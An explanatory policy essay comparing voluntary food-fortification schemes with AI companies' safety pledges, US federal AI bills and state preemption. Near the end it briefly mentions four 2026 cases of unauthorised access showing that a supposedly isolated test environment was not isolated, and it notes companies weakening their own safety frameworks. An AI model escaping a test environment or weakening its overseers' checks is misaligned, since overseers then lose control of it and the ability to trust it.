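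The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. British millers had two years to prepare for folic acid, and flour changed little between 2024 and 2026. The AI models that companies are training 18 months from now may need tests that nobody has yet devised.

### Overriding state law

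Until this winter, the main attempts at a federal AI law came with a proposal to override state laws, known as preemption. CSIS reports that the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress wanted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called this "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 that July. Senator Ted Cruz kept pressing for federal rules to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws.

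In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published the next version, a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for a shorter period of three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the laws in California and New York and found it weaker in some ways and stronger in others. The draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, which the state laws cover to some extent. But it did not require harm for an incident to be reportable, so it could have captured some of the near misses that California's law does not cover.

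The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that the federal override of state laws would take effect quickly, while the tests, measurements and certified assessors that the federal system needed did not exist and would take years to build. In the meantime, nothing would replace the state laws.

By July the sponsors had narrowed the override to three functions, leaving states free to regulate how companies deploy AI, but they still argued for uniformity. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the bill, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office. That worry is reasonable in principle, because a company cannot easily train a different model for each state, but the patchwork for frontier models is small so far. California and New York have similar laws, and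 Illinois's main addition is compulsory audits, a requirement a company could meet everywhere with a single audit.

None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. In about 18 months, the leading proposals had gone from banning state rules for a decade to preserving the stronger ones. The summer's incidents and the earlier work by California and New York probably each explain part of the change. Legislators can hardly claim a federal law improves safety if it would remove protections people already have. The bill that could block state folic acid laws for corn masa has the same problem.

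### Where the bills stand

The immediate prospects for federal AI legislation are poor. Trump still opposes it, and although House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

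Democrats wrote most of the current proposals and will control the new Congress, which should help the proposals pass. Democrats will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto. There are some signs of Republican support. Maloy has backed the strictest bill, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards. A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown in AI.

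The companies' first deadlines fall before the new Congress meets, and the task force's 120 days end about six weeks after that. Legislators will then know whether the six companies hired their auditors and wrote their standards on time. A missed deadline would strengthen the case for a law. If all six companies meet their deadlines, opponents of legislation will say self-regulation is working, although hiring an auditor is the easiest part of the promise to keep.

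## What separates the commitments that held from those that failed

The six companies that signed the White House accord face their first deadlines within weeks. Earlier promises by food producers and AI companies give some idea of what determines whether a commitment holds. In each scheme below, the company that had to act also bore the cost.

| Scheme | Who had to act, and the cost to them | Suppliers | Can outsiders measure the result? | Target and deadline | Outcome |
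|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, iodised salt | Salt packers and importers; small | A few | Yes | Fixed dose | Nearly all households by 1979, later decline |
| Finland, vitamin D | Dairies and makers of spreads; small | A few | Yes | Recommended dose | Almost all took part |
| Switzerland, salt for homes | The cantons' salt company; small | One | Yes | Fixed dose | Has held for a century |
| Switzerland and Germany, salt in processed food | Food makers; small | Many | Yes | None | About a third of products |
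| Denmark, iodised salt, 1998–2000 | Mostly food companies; small | Many | Yes | Fixed dose, no deadline | Few took part, then a mandate |
| Ireland, folic acid | Food companies, partly for marketing | Many | Yes | None | Gone from nearly all bread and milk |
| United States, masa | Flour and tortilla makers; small | One giant, many small | Yes | None | About a twentieth of the intended folic acid, then state laws |
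| New Zealand, bread | Bakers; equipment, recipes, packaging | A few large ones | Yes, with a yearly audit | 25 percent by end of 2014, 50 percent undated | Under a third of the full dose, then a mandate |
| White House pledges, 2023 | AI companies; staff and computing power | 16 | Partly | None | Public evidence for about half the promises |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | AI companies; possibly a lost lead over rivals | 16 at first | Partly | Framework by February 2025 | Frameworks appeared, and several companies later weakened them |
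| White House accord, 2026 | AI companies; auditors, staff | 6 | Partly | Dates in December and January | Too early to say |

Only the schemes with one or a few suppliers reached almost everybody. But the eleven cases differ in too many ways to isolate any one cause, so it helps to start with why a company would volunteer.

### The price of refusing

Economists have studied this question mostly for pollution. Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli developed a widely cited model in a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator offers a polluter a voluntary deal. If the polluter refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a law. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture notes based on Charles Kolstad's textbook, gives the rule for this kind of bargain. The firm accepts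 if

cost of the voluntary deal ≤ chance of a mandate × cost of the mandate

A hypothetical baker sells 50 million loaves a year. A mandate would make it fortify every loaf at 2 cents each, or $1 million a year. Fortifying voluntarily would cost only 1.6 cents a loaf, because the baker could start with the breads that are easiest to fortify. If it expects a 40 percent chance of a mandate without a voluntary deal, refusing the deal has an expected cost of $400,000. It will therefore agree to fortify up to 25 million loaves ($400,000 / $0.016), half its bread. At a 20 percent chance it will agree to fortify up to a quarter of its bread, and at 80 percent it will agree to fortify all of it.

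The regulator will also turn down a deal that does less good than it can expect from waiting for the legislature. Segerson and Miceli found that, with a single firm, some deal always suits both sides, and that a stronger threat of legislation generally makes the firm do more.

The rule assumes that volunteering is cheaper than obeying a law, because a volunteer can choose its own methods. Competition can reverse this. Suppose the baker would lose some customers by fortifying alone, bringing the full cost of volunteering to 4 cents a loaf. Even if a mandate were certain, the baker would volunteer to fortify at most half its bread (1,000,000 / 0.04 = 25 million loaves), and it would be better off with a law that binds its rivals. New Zealand's bakers feared losing sales in this way, and Anthropic applied the same logic when it made its strictest safeguards depend on its competitors.

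### When other firms can do the work

A mandate usually threatens a whole industry, so each firm has a reason to let the others prevent it. If there are twenty such bakers, each may estimate that its own decision changes the chance of a mandate by only 2 percentage points. Refusing to fortify then has an expected cost of $20,000, so the baker would agree to fortify at most 2.5 percent of its bread.

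Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modeled two identical factories that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the factories don't reach that target voluntarily.

- If both factories cut to 8 units, each earns $96.
- If one cuts to 6 and the other does nothing, the first earns $84 and the second $100.
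- If neither cuts, the tax leaves each with $64.

If a factory expects the other to volunteer, it does best by doing nothing. Otherwise it does best by volunteering, since $84 is better than $64. One factory therefore does all the work, which meets the target but costs more in total than sharing the work would.

With a stricter target of 12 units, the lone volunteer would have to cut to 2 and would earn $36, the same as under the tax. It would then have no reason to volunteer, and the agreement could collapse. Free riding therefore does the most damage when the public needs a strict target.

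Dawson and Segerson conclude from their general model that a group of firms will often meet the target while the rest free-ride. Segerson and Miceli thought free riding could make an agreement less likely in the first place. Dawson and Segerson's more hopeful result depends on a numerical target for the industry, a regulator who can measure whether the firms have met it, and a tax that is sure to follow if they haven't. The volunteers must also believe that the deal will fail without them. Two factories might believe that, but a Danish sausage maker in 1998 had no reason to think its choice of salt would decide government policy.

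### Responsible Care

An industry can try to control free riders itself. The best-known attempt is Responsible Care, a programme that the US Chemical Manufacturers Association started in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public barely distinguished one chemical company from another, so one careless company could damage the reputation of all of them.

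Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing their waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but had not expelled any. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks have much the same design. The companies choose their own thresholds and assess themselves, though they publish the frameworks.

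*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, using a federal database in which American factories must report their toxic emissions. The study covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 firms owned the plants, and between 130 and 160 of them belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

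Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. They did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The evidence that membership failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed it.

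Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in these years, so many members could truthfully report great progress. Only the comparison with non-members suggested that the programme had not caused the decline. The same test is hard to run on the AI pledges because almost all the leading American developers signed them.

Members in the study may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier, and the statistical models explained little of the variation between firms. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the results of later studies of self-regulation as ranging from quite effective to counter-productive. They put *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a study of Responsible Care at 3,278 plants, at the counter-productive end. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial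 accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, reached a more favourable result on safety. A plausible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours, so companies have their own reasons to keep promises about accidents.

King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which assesses their plants. It had only a few members, and government regulation limited competition between them. INPO also had a government regulator behind it and twice gave the regulator its own assessments, which in one case ended with a plant shutting down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes how INPO got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the regulator.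 It also notes INPO's close link with the industry's mutual insurer, which gives the owners a financial stake in each other's safety.

King and Lenox suggest from this contrast that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who could be a regulator, independent certifiers or campaigners with good data. Responsible Care later made independent certification compulsory, in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The AI companies' accord requires outside auditors from the start, a step that took the chemical industry about 15 years. But it does not require the auditors to report their findings to a regulator.

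King and Lenox also warn that joining a code can protect a bad company in court, because the company can say it followed accepted practice. Wildeford makes nearly the opposite argument about AI in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Courts judge negligence partly by what is normal in an industry, so once most developers test their models for dangerous abilities, it becomes easier to sue one that doesn't. Both effects can be real, since a widely adopted code increases the legal risk for companies that ignore it and may reduce it for companies that follow it only on paper.

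### The ladder of enforcement

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed that governments rely mostly on cooperation but back it with sanctions. The regulator first tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. A company that can see the next step coming has a reason to cooperate now, and the regulator treats it gently again once it starts to comply.

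Intermediate enforcement steps are important. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. That punishment is so drastic that the regulator can hardly ever use it, and the station knows this. A law that only let the government block an AI model would have the same problem, so it would also need smaller penalties. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a full range of enforcement steps, with requests for information, orders, fines, and the recall of a model. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the first of these.

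Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the bottom. The next level is what they call enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, the government approves them, and the government punishes violations if the company does not. The top two levels are detailed government rules, first with punishment at the regulator's discretion and then with automatic punishment.

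California's SB 53 is enforced self-regulation without the approval step, since nobody in government has to agree that a company's rules are good enough. Purely voluntary commitments have no outside check. Rost notes that when Anthropic changed its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object or demand a justification.

The ladder also describes food policy fairly well. Denmark moved from the bottom step to a mandate within two years. New Zealand legislated a mandate, replaced it with a voluntary standard in 2012, and returned to a mandate in 2023. Britain's flour law provides for a notice before any fine.

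But an enforcement pyramid only works if the regulator is able to escalate, and mills in Morocco and Iraq mostly ignore their countries' fortification rules. Braithwaite later adapted the pyramid because poor countries struggle to escalate against powerful companies, and suggested escalating through networks instead. Campaign groups can be part of such a network, as when they publicly named Gruma and Walmart for selling unfortified tortillas. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that regulators liked the idea partly because it justified the professional freedom they already wanted. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that it works.

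### Five conditions

The theory and the cases suggest that five things help a voluntary commitment hold: few suppliers, low cost, a measurable result, a credible threat of law, and a dated target with an independent audit. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

In the food cases, the number of suppliers best separates the commitments that held from those that failed. Finland's salt importers, the Swiss salt company and the countries with a handful of mills all got fortified food to most people, while no scheme that relied on hundreds of separate food makers did. In theory, this is because a firm with a large share of the market knows that its own choice affects the outcome, as Gruma's did for the American tortilla supply.

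According to the Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances*, Australia's consumer association told a government taskforce that self-regulation worked best with a few large companies. The taskforce's consultant thought it worked better with many competing firms, because a few dominant ones may use a code to limit competition. The evidence from fortification supports the consumer association's view, perhaps because iodine in salt gives companies little opportunity to fix prices. But having few suppliers does not guarantee success. The New Zealand signatories made about 90 percent of the country's packaged bread and still delivered less than a third of the folic acid. In Denmark, one dairy company handles most of the milk, but nobody had asked it to promise anything about iodine.

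Whether a commitment holds depends on its cost to the company minus any benefit, so a low cost alone is not enough. In Switzerland, iodised salt costs the same as plain salt, yet most processed food still contains plain salt. Folic acid adds less than half of 1 percent to the price of masa, but when a company gets nothing in return, even a tiny cost or inconvenience is enough to put it off. Irish food companies added folic acid while it seemed to help their marketing, and mostly stopped later.

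Measurement does not make companies act either, since every food scheme in the table was measurable and most of them disappointed. But it helps a government see when to stop waiting. Denmark could see that most food companies had not switched to iodised salt, and yearly audits showed that New Zealand's bakers had stalled at 38 percent. Ireland measured carefully before it shelved its mandate, but had no plan to act if fortification fell.

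The best evidence that a credible threat of regulation helps voluntary commitments hold comes from outside food. *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the British bird conservation charity RSPB, scored 161 voluntary schemes on whether they met their targets, how ambitious the targets were and how many companies joined. It rated 82 percent of the schemes poor on at least one of these. Of the schemes that ran alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34 percent did at least moderately well on every measure scored, compared with 8 percent of the rest.

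That is a large difference, but the threat may not explain all of it, because the better group also includes schemes that other rules or taxes supported. The RSPB could score fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three measures, and it campaigns for environmental regulation. Still, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several researchers who think voluntary schemes work best when backed by a strong threat of regulation.

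New Zealand is a difficult case for this theory. Its bakers fortified little bread between 2009 and 2012, when a mandate was scheduled, and much more after 2014, by which time the government had dropped it. They may never have believed the mandate would take effect, because a new government had deferred it at once. Or possibly nobody had told them how much bread they had to fortify to avoid it. Either explanation would fit the theory, but nobody measured what the bakers believed, so the case cannot confirm it.

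In 2014 the bakers' commitment gained a dated target and a yearly audit. They met the dated target, 25 percent, a year late, but never reached the 50 percent target, which had no date. The same thing happened with AI companies. The Seoul commitments required companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and Wildeford recounts that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all produced one as the summit approached. The promise to stop developing a model that is too dangerous has no date because it depends on the company's own judgement, and several of the companies have since weakened it.

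New Zealand is the only food case with such a target and audit, so the evidence for this condition is thin, though the research on Responsible Care also supports it. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, one of that study's researchers says more effective programmes tend to have outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum where members can change the rules. Most food codes lack such a forum, but it matters for AI because the right test changes from year to year.

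### How far the food evidence carries over to AI

The nearest published comparison is *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), which draws lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power, where industry bodies helped to improve safety. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can play an important part. There seems to be no published comparison with food fortification, so other researchers have not tested the one made here, and it needs to allow for several differences between fortification and AI.

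The biggest difference is measurement. A laboratory can measure how much folic acid is in a bag of flour, and trials have shown what folic acid does, but there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. A government that fixed a numerical safety standard now might easily choose the wrong number, which is a reason to wait before writing detailed rules.

But weak measurement also makes voluntary promises harder to rely on. In the kind of bargain Segerson and Miceli describe, the regulator can see whether the firm has done what it agreed to do. If nobody can tell that a commitment has failed, nothing prompts the government to replace it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates ways of governing AI models while they are in use, concludes that methods for verifying companies' claims cannot run on self-regulation alone, because someone outside the industry has to vouch for the result. It finds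 that self-regulation has an advantage in one area, keeping a model's written reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. Weak measurement is therefore a reason both to delay fixed standards and to give outside evaluators early access, since that is how the measurements will improve.

The speed of change in AI is an argument both for and against mandates. A statute that named the best safety tests of 2023 would look outdated today. Wildeford adds that well-meant rules can backfire, citing the American environmental review law, which stalls clean energy projects for years and so harms the environment it was meant to help. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, worry that governments could stifle a technology they don't understand. These are mostly arguments against putting technical detail in a statute,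 not against general duties that a regulator can update. Wildeford also points out that aviation had decades to turn voluntary practices into regulations, and there may not be that much time with AI.

The six signatories of the 2026 accord can meet in one room, as Finland's salt firms could. Judging by food, that should make a voluntary agreement easy, but AI developers compete harder than the salt firms did. Adding iodine gave no Finnish importer a lead over another, whereas an AI developer can lose customers, staff and investors through a few weeks' delay. As in the baker example, a company that volunteers is at a greater disadvantage than one obeying a law that binds everyone. King and Lenox also point out that antitrust law often limits the penalties companies can agree to impose on each other, so AI companies may need a government's help even to enforce their own agreement.

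Partial coverage is also worth less for risks such as biological weapons, because one careless developer can undo the others' restraint. A commitment that covers five of six developers could provide much less than five sixths of the protection. The RSPB considers voluntary schemes unsuitable where nearly everyone has to take part, and where the risks are irreversible or poorly understood. Both descriptions fit the worst AI risks, and this difference favours acting early.

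The kind of harm also matters. A neural tube defect is irreversible for the child and the family, but a country that acts late can still protect later pregnancies. Wildeford notes that Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam in Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but that a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it. The Australian taskforce likewise thought self-regulation most effective where there was no high risk of serious or widespread harm.

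The strongest reason for patience is that people know much less about AI risks than they did about folic acid after the 1991 trial, which left no serious doubt about its benefit. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how much any given safeguard reduces the chance, so a strict law might impose large costs for little gain. That uncertainty supports starting with inexpensive duties, such as disclosure, incident reporting and access for evaluators, which are useful even if the danger turns out to be small. It is a much weaker reason to have no law at all. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone was probably insufficient for frontier models, though it often becomes the foundation for later rules.

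### What a voluntary phase teaches, and what it costs

A voluntary phase can improve the law that follows. Denmark learned in 18 months that most food companies would not voluntarily switch to iodised salt. Its mandate covered fewer foods than the voluntary phase had, at a higher dose. New Zealand learned that bakers struggle to dose their dough evenly, and its mandate made flour mills responsible for dosing instead.

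New Zealand suffered far more harm while it learned. Tests had already shown in 2011 that bakers were getting the dose wrong, so the government learned little more about that problem over the next twelve years. Much of the other useful evidence came from Australia, which had a mandate all along. If a mandate would have worked as well in New Zealand as Australia's seemed to, the delay led to about 90 affected pregnancies in its first decade. Britain learned even less from its wait, which may have led to thousands of affected pregnancies.

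How much a government learns depends on whether it collects evidence while it waits. Denmark began monitoring people's thyroids and urine before it introduced iodised salt, and New Zealand had audits. In the United States, the FDA let producers fortify masa without requiring them to report whether they did, so it took campaigners and academics several years to establish that hardly any had.

AI companies have also learned from their voluntary phase. Anthropic found that its thresholds were vaguer than it had expected, and that it could build filters against weapons questions at a reasonable cost. The four cases of unauthorised access that it reported in 2026 showed that a test environment thought to be isolated may not be. Lawmakers can use all of this, but they learned of much of it only because companies chose to publish it.

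A government does not have to keep commitments voluntary to go on learning, because it can also study places that already have mandates. Australia's mandate gave New Zealand evidence on blood folate within a year, long before the bakers' code existed. Illinois will soon provide similar evidence on compulsory audits of AI companies, and the European Union will provide evidence on whether a regulator can judge a company's safeguards.
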